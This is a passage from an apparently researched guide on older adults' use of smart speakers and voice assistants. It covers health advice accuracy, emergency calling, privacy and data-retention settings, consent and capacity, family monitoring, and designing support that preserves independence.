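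People said they would follow the harmful advice in 54 of 128 trials. They planned to contact a health professional more often when they heard the warning (19 of 64 trials) than when they didn't (4 of 64). But in the other 45 trials with the warning, they planned to do something else. Some participants thought the warning was there to protect the company, and some said they would stop listening if they heard it every time.

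People accepted the bad advice in 33 of 64 trials after the assistant repeated the question correctly, and in 21 of 64 after it garbled the question. Reading a question back is still worthwhile because it exposes mishearing, but people may assume that an assistant that heard them correctly is also giving correct advice.

More detailed warnings have limits too. In an online experiment with 500 people, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard disclaimer with cards explaining particular risks of language models. The cards lowered trust moderately, and more so when they were about health, but overall they did not make people more confident about when to rely on the answers. That confidence rose among people who already understood AI fairly well and fell among those who like analytical thinking less. Such a warning can therefore leave someone more doubtful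 without telling her what to do about it.

There is little evidence that naming sources makes an assistant's health answers safer. Participants in the 2018 study trusted Siri most, partly because it showed them websites to choose from, but more than a quarter of their decisions with Siri were potentially harmful. Google Assistant named its sources aloud, which didn't always help. It told one participant that the answer came from Xanax-wiki.com, and the participant decided to take Xanax and melatonin together, although the passage said that the two interact. Naming a source is useful to people who can judge it or look it up, but for others it may just make the answer sound more official.

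The case for follow-up questions is stronger, since missing information caused problems in both the 2018 and 2026 studies. In 7 of the 16 conversations that began with too little information, Bean's participants added symptoms later, sometimes in response to the model's questions. *CARE-Bench* (2026) argues that when someone describes a symptom vaguely, the best reply may be a few targeted questions and a brief safety precaution, instead of a long answer that mixes home remedies with emergency warnings. This should suit speech particularly well, because long answers are hard to follow by ear. But questions take time, so the assistant should tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance before asking anything.

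Sending everyone to a doctor also has drawbacks. ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 65% of responses to minor problems, usually by advising an appointment for something that would have cleared up at home. For an older person, an unnecessary appointment may mean a taxi ride, a day of worry and less trust in the next warning.

The most promising design would probably combine these remedies. If someone asked about a cold medicine, the assistant would repeat the question, ask what else they take, give a short answer with its source, and say, "Ring your pharmacist before you take it." Saying whom to ring, and when, gives the person a way to act on any doubts. Bickmore's team recommends reading back every question but limiting warnings to answers that people might act on. None of these studies tested the full combination with older people.

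### Reporting symptoms

A woman who tells her voice assistant that her ankles are swollen may believe she has told her doctor. Whether she has depends on who receives the report and when they read it, so the household and the clinic have to settle both beforehand.

Chen and colleagues point out that existing voice tools such as blood pressure logs mostly just store what someone dictates. These tools are little use to a person with memory problems, who may forget to take the reading. They could also be worse than a paper chart if the person assumes that the software is monitoring the readings.

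Numbers are easy to mishear. "115" and "150" sound alike but mean very different things for blood pressure, so the assistant should repeat each reading and wait for the user to confirm it. A clinic that uses a language model for check-ins should also make sure the model asks every question, because ARC skipped required steps. The clinic's records should show a missing answer about chest pain differently from an answer of "no chest pain".

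Until the person hears from a human being, she should assume that nobody has read her report. If she feels worse, she should phone.

### Calling for help

Calling for help in an emergency is the most valuable task a speaker might do for someone who lives alone, but also the one most likely to fail without warning. Alexa doesn't normally call 911, so what happens in an emergency depends on how someone has set up the speaker.

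When a user says "Alexa, call for help," Amazon's free emergency contact feature calls and texts one person the user has chosen. According to Amazon's *What Is an Alexa Emergency Contact?*, neither the call nor the text works if the Wi-Fi is down or the number is wrong, and a text won't reach an ordinary landline. The chosen person may also have their phone off, in which case nobody will know to come.

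With the paid Emergency Assist subscription, available only in the 50 US states, the same words connect the caller to a trained agent. According to Amazon's *Urgent Response FAQs*, the agent doesn't send an ambulance automatically, because someone has to say what is wrong. If the call drops before that, the agent may call the speaker back. If nobody answers, the agent phones up to three emergency contacts and asks permission to send help. A man who collapses straight after saying "call for help" may therefore depend on one of these contacts answering, and the FAQs don't cover what happens if none does.

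By default, help goes to the address entered at set-up, which could be the daughter's if she registered the speaker in her own home.

According to Google's instructions, users make emergency calls by tapping a button in the Google Home app, so the feature can't help someone lying on the kitchen floor with her phone in the bedroom.

Subscribers can make a test call by saying "Alexa, test the emergency helpline" to each device. An automated system answers, so the test shows that the speaker can connect but doesn't check the rest of the plan. A family using the free feature should test it too, after warning the contact. In both cases, the person who may need help should give the command from the places where she might fall.

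A speaker won't work in a power cut, even if it passes every test. Someone at real risk of falling needs another way to call for help, such as a pendant or a mobile phone within reach, with the speaker as an extra.

### What older people would allow

Larubbio and colleagues report that the older Black adults interviewed for Harrington and Egede's 2023 study of health chatbots thought people should use assistants only for low-risk health questions.

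A question that sounds harmless, such as "What is ginseng?", may still lead to a dangerous decision. In Bickmore's 2018 study, one participant had to find out whether it was safe to take ginseng with Coumadin. Alexa defined both words correctly, and the participant concluded that the combination was safe. The judges rated this mistake as potentially fatal.

It is safer to judge a question by what the person will do with the answer. If she only wants to know what her doctor meant by "atrial fibrillation", a mistake will probably do little harm. If the answer might lead her to start, stop or change a medicine, or to put off getting help, she should check it with a professional.

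Some older people also want more from assistants than this line allows. Larubbio and colleagues cite design workshops in which older people saw assistants as a way to get support with sex, drug use, isolation or dementia, which they might not want to raise with a doctor or relative. A strict rule against such questions could leave them with nobody to ask. Larubbio's team also reports that older people want assistants to learn about their health experiences, citing sources including a 2022 study by Brewer and colleagues of how older adults use voice assistants to look for health information. An assistant that had information about the warfarin could give a better answer about the ginseng, but the user would give up some privacy.

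Whether a task is low-risk also depends on who is speaking. In Harrington and colleagues' 2022 study of older Black adults using a voice assistant for health information, a participant said that using it was "kind of like code-switching", which means changing how one speaks to suit the listener. Someone who has to do that to ask about the weather may find it much harder when she is frightened or in pain. Bickmore's team excluded non-native English speakers from its 2018 study because the assistants misheard them so often in a pilot, which means the results probably understate the risk for them. If a son sets up the speaker and it understands him perfectly, that is little evidence that it will understand his mother.

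## Setting up consent, data sharing and access for family and clinicians

Whoever sets up a smart speaker decides who can see what it records, often without realising it, because the app applies a default for every question they skip. Suppose Margaret, the invented 79-year-old with the phone alarm, has since lost much of her sight. Her husband has agreed to a speaker in one room, and her daughter has come round to set it up. The daughter faces seven decisions, covered here in roughly the order she will meet them. Companies often change these settings, so the menus described here are worth rechecking on the day of setup.

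### Whose account

Margaret's daughter could register the speaker to her own account or to one in Margaret's name. Using her own is quicker and would let her fix problems from home, but it would also give her the history of everything her parents ask. Families' usual mistake is to treat this arrangement as temporary, since few will change the account once the reminders work.

An account in Margaret's name is the better choice, with her daughter doing the typing. Margaret may still want someone else to have the password, because she can no longer read the screen. One compromise is to keep the password in a sealed envelope in a kitchen drawer. Her daughter can open the envelope in a crisis, and Margaret can tell by touch whether anyone has opened it.

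Google makes it easier to keep people separate. If a speaker recognises someone's voice through Voice Match, Google stores that person's requests in their own account. Google warns that members of a shared home get "broad rights", but it also offers a limited Member role. According to 9to5Google, a Member can by default only use the devices, which includes watching a live camera feed. They need extra permission to see "Activity" such as camera history. A Member can't add or edit devices, so a daughter who fixes the devices would need more access than one who just visits.

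Apple files Siri requests under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't tied to the person's account, according to its *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026. Margaret's daughter should therefore not be able to use Margaret's Apple password to get a list of her mother's questions from Apple's servers, although the device itself keeps a history.

### Which room

Margaret's husband has agreed to a speaker in only one room. The kitchen seems the better choice, provided he can find the mute button, because the speaker would be close to the tablets and the kettle. In the bedroom it would be within reach at night, but it could also pick up the couple's most private conversations.

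According to Amazon, Live View may still work when Drop In is disabled if the device's camera is on. A daughter who turns off Drop In to protect her parents' privacy may therefore leave the video feed available. Buying a speaker without a camera avoids the problem.

A screen also has drawbacks in a shared room, where a visitor such as a plumber could read the owner's reminders. Crossland's *How carers can use Amazon Echo and other smart tech* lists being able to see reminders, and not only hear them, as an advantage of the Echo Show 8. That would help someone who is hard of hearing. In a home with several Google speakers, the owner can turn off "personal results", such as reminders and calendar entries, on each device separately. Hospital appointments could then be read out in the bedroom but not in the kitchen.

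### Which voice apps

It is safest to start with no added apps, because the assistant can set a reminder by itself. A pharmacy's app may be worth adding if it does something Margaret needs, such as ordering repeat prescriptions, but it means another company will keep its own records.

By default, Amazon doesn't give app developers a user's name or email address, but it gives each developer an advertising identifier for the device. If Alexa recognises who is speaking, the developer may also receive a number that distinguishes Margaret from her husband. If a user turns off personalised advertising, Amazon tells developers not to use the identifier for that purpose, but it still sends the identifier and relies on them to comply.

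Amazon has a separate switch for its own personalised advertising. Amazon says, for example, that someone who orders paper towels may then see or hear advertisements for cleaning products. Someone who orders incontinence pads could presumably get related advertisements in the living room, so this switch is worth finding on the first day.

Many households will try several apps in the first week and then forget about them. The privacy menu in the Alexa app lists the permissions the household has granted, and a relative can read the list aloud to Margaret.

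### What the company keeps, and for how long

A few Echo owners could once stop their voice recordings from leaving the house by using "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", a setting that processed speech on the device. Amazon withdrew it on March 28, 2025, explaining that new generative AI features needed its servers, according to SecurityWeek. Gizmodo's *Amazon Will Listen to All Your Voice Recordings If You Use Alexa* reports that the setting existed only in the United States, on the latest Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15. If owners using the setting did nothing, Amazon switched them to "Don't save recordings", under which it deletes each recording after processing it.

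According to The Independent, about 0.03% of Echo users had turned the old setting on, so very few people lost a feature they were using. But Echo owners can no longer choose to have requests handled entirely at home. Some Echo devices can still control lights and plugs when the internet is down, but they send Amazon the recordings once they reconnect.

The three main assistants now keep the following:

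| | Alexa | Gemini for Home | Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the company processes speech | Its servers | Its servers | On the device where possible, otherwise its servers |
| Voice recordings | Kept, deleted after 3 or 18 months, or not saved | Not used to improve AI models, or shared with human reviewers, without separate consent | Not stored unless the user opts in |
| Text of requests | Kept for the same period, or for 30 days after a chat's last use if recordings are not saved | 18 months by default; 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion are also possible | Up to two years, or longer for a small sample that staff have reviewed |
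| Least the user can choose for the text | 30 days, or manual deletion | Up to 24 hours | No shorter period for Apple's copy |

Apple keeps the text of requests for a long time, but that text is the hardest for a relative to read. Someone who worries more about companies than relatives might prefer Google, which keeps requests for 24 hours if Home History is turned off. Turning it off also stops Google from using the requests to train its AI models, according to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*.

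With Alexa, choosing "Don't save recordings" also deletes voice IDs, the stored voice patterns that let Alexa tell one person from another. If Margaret wants the speaker to recognise her, automatic deletion after three months is a reasonable compromise, though Amazon warns that this may stop voice ID working too. If she doesn't, "Don't save recordings" is better. With either setting, her daughter shouldn't assume that no record remains, because the text of what Margaret said stays for at least a month unless someone deletes it.

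Owners of the original Alexa can turn on a setting that lets them say "Delete everything I said today". According to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*, this doesn't work with Alexa+, whose users must go to the app or website. Margaret has a speaker because she can't read a screen, so automatic deletion matters more for her than for most people. Without it, she would need someone's help to delete a question that she may not want them to see.

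### Who may see the usage log

A daughter who asks for the voice assistant's log usually wants to know something narrower, such as whether her mother is up. The log is a poor way to find out, because her mother's husband could be the one asking about the weather at seven o'clock. It also shows the daughter many things she didn't ask about.

Families often grant broad access for a narrow purpose. For example, they might turn on Drop In for emergencies without noticing that it also shows whether someone has recently been near the speaker. Emergency contacts learn much less through Amazon's paid Emergency Assist service, which notifies them when someone calls the helpline and when the call ends. They don't need access to the history for that.

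Letting a relative see more can be worthwhile, because a change in someone's routine can be the first sign of illness, and some older people like knowing that someone would notice. If Margaret wants this, she should know what her daughter can see and how to stop sharing it. Her daughter should think about it too, since she may feel guilty if she can check every morning and forgets to.

### What reaches the clinician

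Margaret could tell her doctor about her readings at an appointment, approve a summary before the assistant sends it, or let the readings go to the clinic automatically. Automatic sending suits a clinic that needs to spot a trend, and it works on days when she forgets. If the assistant reads her the summary first, she can catch a misheard number and remove anything she considers private, but she might also remove a fall she is embarrassed about.

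Whichever she chooses, the clinic should receive the answers it asked for and nothing from the rest of her history.

A clinic can easily mistake a household assistant for a confidential way to reach the nurse. Google asks Gemini for Home users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a human reviewer to see. Google removes identifying details before reviewers read anything, but a clinic that had patients report symptoms through Gemini for Home would still be asking them to ignore that advice.

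Emergencies justify more sharing. Amazon's *Set Up Alexa Emergency Assist* describes an optional section for medical conditions and gate codes, which Amazon passes to its helpline agents and first responders. A paramedic has good reason to know that Margaret takes a blood thinner, and is unlikely to find out any other way if she can't speak.

### When someone visits

If Google doesn't recognise a visitor's voice, it may store their requests in the owner's account, where the owner can read them. Google asks owners to tell their guests about this. Saying "Hey Google, turn on Guest Mode" stops this storage and also stops the speaker from giving out personal results. Anyone in the room can turn Guest Mode off, so it protects more against accidental disclosure than against someone deliberately seeking personal information.

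Google's Continued Conversation keeps the microphone on briefly for follow-up questions. Once someone enables it, it applies to everyone in the home. Gadget Hacks points out that guests can't opt in individually.

The household can mute an Echo's microphones or put the speaker away. Muting makes sense when a friend visits to talk about her own illness. If Margaret relies on the speaker to call for help, she may prefer to leave it on, tell her friend it is there and let her friend choose which room they talk in.

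Hosts tend to think about what the speaker might overhear and forget that it might announce something private in front of guests. A reminder worded as "Margaret, it's eight o'clock" reveals nothing private at dinner. "Do Not Disturb" blocks Drop In calls, which is useful when a paid carer is helping her wash.

### Why one signature is weak consent

Most of these decisions are made when someone taps "I agree" on a phone, and often that person isn't the one who will use the speaker. When someone accepts the terms of Gemini for Home, Google applies the acknowledgement to "all current and future devices and users in the home" and suggests discussing it with the others. Margaret's daughter could therefore accept for her father, who never wanted a microphone.

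Even if Margaret signs for herself, she can only agree to what she understands. People in the card-sorting study thought of Amazon as a delivery service. Someone who thinks this and agrees to "share data with Amazon" has agreed to something different from what will happen to their data.

Percy Campbell (2023), in *Aging in Place with Google and Amazon Smart Speakers*, describes the same difficulty in Canada, where privacy law for companies depends on meaningful consent. She argues that such consent is hard to obtain from smart speaker users, especially older people with little experience of technology.

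The terms can also change after someone signs. When Amazon withdrew the option to keep Echo recordings at home, the owners who had chosen it gave no new consent. Amazon emailed them and changed their settings if they did nothing. An older person whose son had set up the account might never have seen the email.

People in the card-sorting study got tired when asked about each information flow separately, even in a short version. Using this approach to set up consent would now take more questions, because the assistant has since gained email, shopping and memory.

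### Four ways of asking

Designers and families have four main options. The comparison below is a judgement based on the evidence so far and does not come from a trial.

| Approach | Main strength | Main weakness | Best used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective defaults | Protect people who never open the settings | Someone else chooses, and may turn off a feature the person wants | Storage periods, cameras, advertising, Drop In |
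| Short spoken explanation | Works without a screen, at the moment it matters | Easy to forget, and others may overhear | The first time a new recipient will get something |
| Repeated consent | Catches changes in health, household or company terms | People get used to saying yes | After a change |
| Review before sharing | The person judges the actual words | Takes effort, and she may remove something important | Reports to a clinician or relative |

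Privacy protection should rely mainly on default settings. Amazon's old local setting was protective, but owners had to find it and turn it on, and hardly any did. This was partly because the setting had limited availability, but a protection that people must look for will mostly reach those who already know a lot about privacy.

A spoken explanation has to be short enough to follow by ear, such as "I can send today's blood pressure to your nurse. Amazon keeps a copy. Your daughter won't see it. Shall I send it?" This names each recipient before any data is shared. The explanation must also be true, and "Your daughter won't see it" would be false if the smart speaker were on the daughter's account.

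The best time to ask for consent again is after a change, such as a new carer, a new diagnosis or an upgrade to Alexa+. Asking every morning would soon become useless, because people stop paying attention to a question they hear every day. Saying no should be as easy as saying yes, and Margaret should still get her reminders if she refuses.

She could then review the few things that go to another person, which might mean one decision a week, and leave everything else on the default settings.

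### What older people asked for in design workshops

Larubbio and colleagues' 2025 paper on assistants as social support summarizes design research involving older people. In one co-design study of voice assistants for health, participants worried about surveillance of sensitive information and suggested sharing it on a need-to-know basis. They also wanted to control whether an assistant would mention something it had learned in private within earshot of someone they didn't trust.

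The first request is fairly easy to meet by hand. A family can write down what each recipient needs to know in order to help. For example, a nurse needs blood pressure readings and a daughter needs to know if her mother has called for help, but neither needs to know what else the mother asks the voice assistant.

Discretion around visitors is harder to set up because current controls depend on the account, the device or a recognised voice, whereas the participants were thinking about who is in the room. An assistant would need a camera or another sensor to detect a visitor who hasn't spoken, which would mean closer monitoring of the household. Even that wouldn't show that Margaret trusts her neighbour but not her brother-in-law. She would probably be better served by a simpler rule that the assistant says nothing about health unless she asks, and then offers to wait until she is alone.

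Older people have also worked around the problem. In an observational study by Cuadra and colleagues (2022), people using a voice assistant together in a public place had side conversations that they kept from it. Larubbio's team presents this partly as a failure of the assistant, which couldn't handle several users at once.

Larubbio and colleagues also describe a study by Chang and colleagues (2024), who showed older adults storyboards in which an assistant shared information with people in their care network. Participants thought who the assistant works for should change as a person ages. They wanted it to preserve the older person's control for as long as possible, and to share more if that person's health declines.

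That is a sensible principle, but someone has to decide when the decline has happened. If the daughter decides alone, she can give herself access whenever she is worried. Margaret could write down now what would count as decline, such as getting lost on the way home or missing her tablets three days running, and name someone other than her daughter to confirm it. The agreement should also specify how the extra access ends, because people recover from infections and operations, and a family used to having that access may not think to end it.

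### When the person has cognitive impairment

Mild cognitive impairment does not by itself prevent someone from giving consent. Capacity means being able to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. A person might be able to decide whether to use a voice assistant for music and reminders but not whether to use a service that analyses their speech, and they may find deciding easier in the morning than in the evening.

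The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, sets out a clear test of whether a person has the capacity to make a decision. The person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it up and communicate a choice. Adults are presumed to have capacity, and an unwise decision isn't proof that they lack it. Laws differ elsewhere, but the same questions are useful wherever a voice assistant is being set up.

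Many people who would fail the test alone can pass it with help. In supported decision-making, someone helps the person to understand and express a choice, but the choice remains hers. Texas and British Columbia, among other places, recognise formal agreements of this kind. For a smart speaker, the helper might do the following:

- choose her best time of day, with the speaker on the table in front of her
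- ask about one recipient at a time, by name
- ask her to explain in her own words who will hear or read what she says
- come back on another day and see whether her answer is the same

The helper shouldn't be the relative who wants the monitoring, however kind that relative is.

If an older woman can't decide about using a voice assistant even with help, someone with legal authority may have to decide for her. The decision-maker should consider what she used to say about privacy and choose the least intrusive option that would work. Her reactions still matter after that. If she keeps putting a tea towel over the speaker, she is objecting, whether or not she remembers what it is. If she has forgotten agreeing to Drop In, which lets approved contacts connect without her answering, she may also be frightened when her son's voice comes from the speaker.

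### When a relative wants monitoring and the person does not

*My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching* (Rowlands, 2026) summarises an article by Steven Blum, who monitors his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away using Sensi, a listening device that goes much further than a voice assistant. Blum says it records coughs, toilet flushes and bits of private conversation. Blum asked for his father's consent, and his father found the device "pretty weird" but "worth it", according to The Hustle's *How age tech is keeping grandma out of a nursing home*.

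The summary includes the question of whether an 86-year-old can truly grasp what he is agreeing to. This is a little unfair to people his age, since many 40-year-olds couldn't say what their own phones record. Age isn't evidence of incapacity, and Blum's father seems to have understood well enough that he was putting up with the device in exchange for staying in his own home.

Relatives who want monitoring have serious reasons. They may be the only people who would notice a fall, and many live too far away to visit easily. If the alternative is a care home, monitoring may leave the person with more freedom overall. The Hustle cites an AARP figure that 25% of caregivers already use apps, video, wearables or other systems to monitor the people they look after.

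An older person who refuses monitoring also has serious reasons. Monitoring shortens the wait for help after a fall but doesn't prevent it. A friend of Blum's told him, "When I'm old, I'd like the right to fall down." Monitoring also makes home less private, because a mother can no longer grumble about her son without wondering whether he will hear.

If she has the capacity to refuse, her refusal should settle the matter. Her son can still tell her that he is frightened and ask what she would accept instead. She may agree to a pendant, a phone call at nine each morning, or a neighbour with a key. A one-month trial with an agreed end date is also fair, provided the device is removed if she still dislikes it. Installing it secretly is the worst option, because if she finds out, she may stop trusting both the speaker and her son.

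If she lacks capacity for this decision, safety should count for more, but only as far as the actual risk requires. If she wanders at night, for example, a sensor on the front door may be enough, and it doesn't record her telephone calls.

### When health privacy law applies

In the United States and Canada, whether health privacy laws apply depends mostly on who holds the information, so they may not protect it wherever it goes, as people often assume they do. In the European Union, protection depends more on the kind of information.

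| | Health rules usually apply when | They usually don't when | What applies instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A provider or insurer covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, collects the information, or a company does so on its behalf | She tells her own speaker about her symptoms | Federal law against unfair or deceptive practices, and some state laws |
| European Union | Any organisation covered by the GDPR, the general data protection law, handles data about someone's health | A relative handles it for purely personal or household purposes | Little data protection law, though other laws may apply |
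| Canada | A clinic, hospital or pharmacy covered by a provincial health information law holds it | A technology company collects it for its own service | PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for companies, or a similar provincial law |

In the United States, the legal protection for a remark such as "my ankles are swollen" may depend on which voice service a person uses. If Margaret lived there and said it to a check-in service that her hospital had hired, HIPAA would normally cover it, and the hospital would need a contract requiring the company to protect it. If she just asked Alexa what causes swollen ankles, HIPAA wouldn't apply. It also wouldn't cover test results that she read aloud to Alexa, even if they came from her hospital records.

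Some American states protect some of the health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, requires companies outside HIPAA to get consent before collecting health data they don't need for the service a person asked for.

The GDPR treats health data as a special category that organisations may use only on listed grounds, such as explicit consent or the provision of care. The rule applies to Amazon and Google as well as hospitals. The household exemption probably covers a daughter who reads her mother's history out of concern, but it wouldn't cover a care agency that did the same.

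Under Canada's PIPEDA, consent is valid only if the person can reasonably be expected to understand the nature, purpose and consequences of what they are agreeing to. Read strictly, this standard is hard to meet when an older person's son sets up the speaker for them.

### Cases over voice recordings

The best-known American case concerned children. *Everything you say to your Echo will be sent to Amazon* reports that Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million in civil penalties. The Federal Trade Commission had accused the company of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to delete data fully when parents asked. Amazon said it kept recordings until parents deleted them so that parents could see how their children used Alexa. The case relied heavily on a federal law protecting the data of children under 13, and older adults have no equivalent law.

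Apple agreed in January 2025 to pay $95 million to settle a class action by people who said Siri had activated by mistake and recorded their private conversations. Users could claim up to $20 per device. Apple denied wrongdoing, so the settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true. It later said that it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles (heise online, *Siri class action lawsuit*) and that it keeps audio only from users who opt in (*Apple Highlights Privacy Commitment After Settling Siri Spying Lawsuit*, 2025).

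European regulators can act quickly. In 2019, after reports that contractors were listening to Google Assistant recordings, Hamburg's data protection authority opened proceedings, and Google paused the practice across the European Union for at least three months.

All three cases were about what companies did with recordings, so they would be little help to a mother who discovers that her son has been reading the questions she asks Alexa. She would probably have to raise it with him herself.

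## Designing support that leaves the person able to manage without it

Even with perfect privacy settings, Margaret could lose the habit of remembering her evening tablet. Whether she does will depend on how the speaker helps her and what she can rely on when it stops working. Designers make most of these choices, but a household can change some of them.

### Waiting for a request or speaking first

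Most people in Santini's focus groups wanted a reactive assistant, one that acts only when asked, because it left them in charge. But such an assistant is little use to someone who forgets to ask. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) looks back on studies in which 26 people with mild cognitive impairment and their care partners had a Google speaker at home for ten weeks. They had to start every interaction, and the researchers concluded that users "had infinite autonomy but often could not benefit from the system."

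People may also want prompts on some days and not on others. Tsiourti, Joly and colleagues (2014), in *Virtual Assistive Companions for Older Adults*, asked older people, professional carers and psychologists about a virtual companion meant to supplement human care. According to *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health*, the 20 older participants, from the Netherlands and Switzerland, hoped the companion would keep an up-to-date plan of their day, check whether they were following it and decide when to remind them. Some liked the idea of unrequested prompts, such as a reminder to exercise, but wanted to be able to switch them off completely. The study collected expectations, so it doesn't show how often people would use the off switch.

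Muting an Echo's microphones doesn't meet this request, because the speaker can still talk. With a full off switch, someone who turns reminders off for a Sunday family lunch may not turn them back on. A pause that ends by itself the next morning would be a better first option, with a permanent off switch for those who want it.

Another compromise is to agree on check-in times in advance. Zubatiy's team is now putting Echo Dots into the flats of people who live independently in an assisted-living community. Twice a day, at times each person has chosen, a voice app called Robin checks in and tells them about the weather, community activities and any reminders. The study is at an early stage, so it doesn't yet show whether the check-ins help.

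Unprompted help can be unwelcome even at an agreed time. Earlier research summarised in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) found that how much people welcome it depends on what they are doing and who is there, as well as on the person. *Building Proactive Voice Assistants* (2020) warns that such help can interrupt people or reveal private information to others. Margaret may always be free at nine, but on some mornings her neighbour will be in the kitchen too and could overhear.

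### Prompting or doing the task

Suppose it is Margaret's sister's birthday. An assistant could remind Margaret, offer to place a call, or write and send a greeting. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* recommends avoiding functions that merely replace what people do, and suggests prompting them to contact relatives instead. Alexa+ can now draft and send email, so letting it handle the greeting may be easiest, but that leaves out the conversation with her sister.

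A household can choose a different level of help for each stage of a task. The position paper *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) divides looking up health information into stages, such as choosing sources, wording the question and digesting the results. When choosing sources, the assistant might search only where it is told to, or pick sources from the person's past searches. An warns that doing more for the person saves effort but may encourage overreliance. A woman with poor sight might want the assistant to read and summarise everything but still choose the sources herself.

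A smart speaker can take over remembering when to take medicine. Chang, Sheng and Gu (2024), in *Investigating the Integration and the Long-Term Use of Smart Speakers*, interviewed 20 people in Shanghai, aged 61 to 77, who had used a speaker for at least six months. Participants said the speaker now reminded them of medicine times they used to have to keep in mind. One 73-year-old woman kept her speaker with her medicine box in the corner of the kitchen where she fetched water. This is a good arrangement because seeing the box or the corner can still remind her to take her medicine when the speaker is silent. Another woman said that her speaker sometimes "simply didn't respond".

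A delayed prompt would give a woman who takes a tablet at eight the chance to remember it herself. The speaker would remind her at quarter past only if she hadn't already told it that she had taken the tablet. But she would have to report each dose, which would create another record. If she took the tablet and forgot to say so, the speaker would remind her to take it again.

In a study by Zubatiy and colleagues, seven pairs used an assistant for 20 weeks. It reminded the person with mild cognitive impairment in each pair to take medicines and checked whether they had. One user, who thought they had taken their medicine, replied, "Are you sure I have not taken it". People told the assistant about their pill organisers and changes to their schedules, but it couldn't use this information. About 38% of user interactions came from such breakdowns.

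That user's doubt is partly a good sign, because it shows she is still keeping track. The assistant would do best to answer, "I don't know. Check tonight's compartment in your pill box." This is honest and directs her to better evidence than her memory or the speaker. None of these studies tested whether delayed prompts or answers like this one keep people in practice.

Dependence can also be hidden. In the larger Google speaker study, care partners set up most of the reminders, and they tended to take over the work rather than keep teaching the commands. A man who seems to manage well with a speaker may be depending on his wife to maintain it. If she goes into hospital, the reminders will continue, but they will be wrong as soon as his prescription changes.

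### Fixed or adjustable help

Older people differ in how much guidance they want. In *Polite or Direct?* (2022), a study of a speaker with a screen, some users preferred to explore on their own and sometimes tapped the screen to skip the voice prompts. Others were happy to be led, and one said, "I just gotta listen." Any fixed level of guidance would annoy one group or the other.

The same person may also want different help later. Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, showed storyboards of possible assistants to 16 healthy older people and to nine people with memory problems, each with a family carer. The healthy participants worried that accepting an assistant might raise their chances of developing dementia, though the study did not test whether it does. Yet if their memory began to fail, they wanted immediate access to an assistant that already knew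 them well. Waiting until then to start using one would make this hard, because an assistant needs a long time to get to know someone.

*Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* proposes matching the assistant's role to three stages of ageing. It takes the stages from work by Caldeira and colleagues and the roles from a general scheme for sharing control between people and AI.

| Stage | The person's situation | Proposed role for the assistant |
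|---|---|---|
| Active coping | Manages daily life with little help | Helps with particular tasks while the person stays in control |
| Adaptive coping | Has a specific impairment or risk, such as falling | Takes on delegated tasks, such as watching for signs of an emergency and contacting a carer |
| Passive coping | Has lost much of their autonomy and needs extensive care | Handles whole parts of a task, as one part of that care |

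No trial has tested this proposal. It is a helpful reminder that the right amount of help changes, but a person's abilities don't all decline at the same rate. Margaret would be at the second stage for her sight and the first for almost everything else, so a single setting would give her too much help with some things or too little with others.

The proposal also raises a privacy problem. To judge someone's stage, the assistant would have to infer their physical functioning, thinking, mood and social role from their conversations. In effect, it would constantly assess their decline. The review acknowledges that this conflicts with older people's concern for privacy, and suggests clearer consent and tutorials.

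The extra data may not make support much more personal, either. Viranda and colleagues gave ARC, their spoken coaching assistant, a profile of each participant and summaries of earlier sessions. Its replies strongly reflected the general topic but only modestly reflected the individual, although three days gave it little time to learn. Participants were generally more comfortable with ARC using their information than with sharing it with clinicians or care partners. They might therefore accept an assistant that used their information to adjust its help, but object if it explained those adjustments to a care partner, such as a daughter.

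An assistant that wrongly judges a person to be declining could also cause a decline. If it mistook a bad week with flu for lasting decline and took over more tasks, the person would get less practice and might then do worse at those tasks, which would seem to confirm the judgement.

Asking her is cheaper and needs much less data. Every few months, the assistant or a relative could ask whether she wants more help, less or the same with each task. Some people will deny that they are struggling, so any signs of decline they wrote down earlier will also help.

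### A plain or humanlike manner

Participants in Tsiourti's study liked the idea of humanlike communication but disagreed about humanlike looks. According to *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health*, the Dutch participants preferred realistic human figures, while the Swiss preferred cartoons because they found the human figures impersonal and too serious. Participants wanted a friendly tone for daily activities and a neutral, professional one for medical matters. They also thought companionship would motivate them to do healthy things such as exercise.

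The drawback is that people get attached. A 73-year-old man in Shanghai told Chang, Sheng and Gu that his speaker was "a well-behaved little girl, just like my granddaughter." He enjoyed hearing it reply, so he asked it questions he could already answer. The researchers found that such bonds helped people accept occasional faults. Forgiving a wrong song is harmless, but someone who forgives a missed medicine reminder may not tell anyone about it.

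According to the review, attachment can also lead people to reveal more than they realise, because they may come to trust an assistant as they would a friend or relative.

Older assistants often spoiled the effect by failing to help. Zubatiy and colleagues describe a participant who told the speaker that it was their 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas. The speaker answered, "I don't know how to help with that." Large language models rarely fail so bluntly, but they can still disappoint. A former English teacher said that Robin discussed her book like "a student who used SparkNotes", a website of study guides.

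A humanlike manner probably contributes to attachment, but it isn't the only cause. The woman who decorated her Echo Show and feared unplugging it was attached to a device with a name and a voice but no face. She lived alone during a pandemic, which may have mattered more than the design. None of these studies compared people's later attachment to plain and humanlike versions of the same assistant.

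For now, designers can keep the natural conversation that people want and leave out any suggestion that the assistant has feelings. "Good morning, it's raining" is friendly enough. "I missed you" is untrue and gives a lonely person a reason to feel guilty about switching the device off.

### How reliable reminders can leave someone worse prepared

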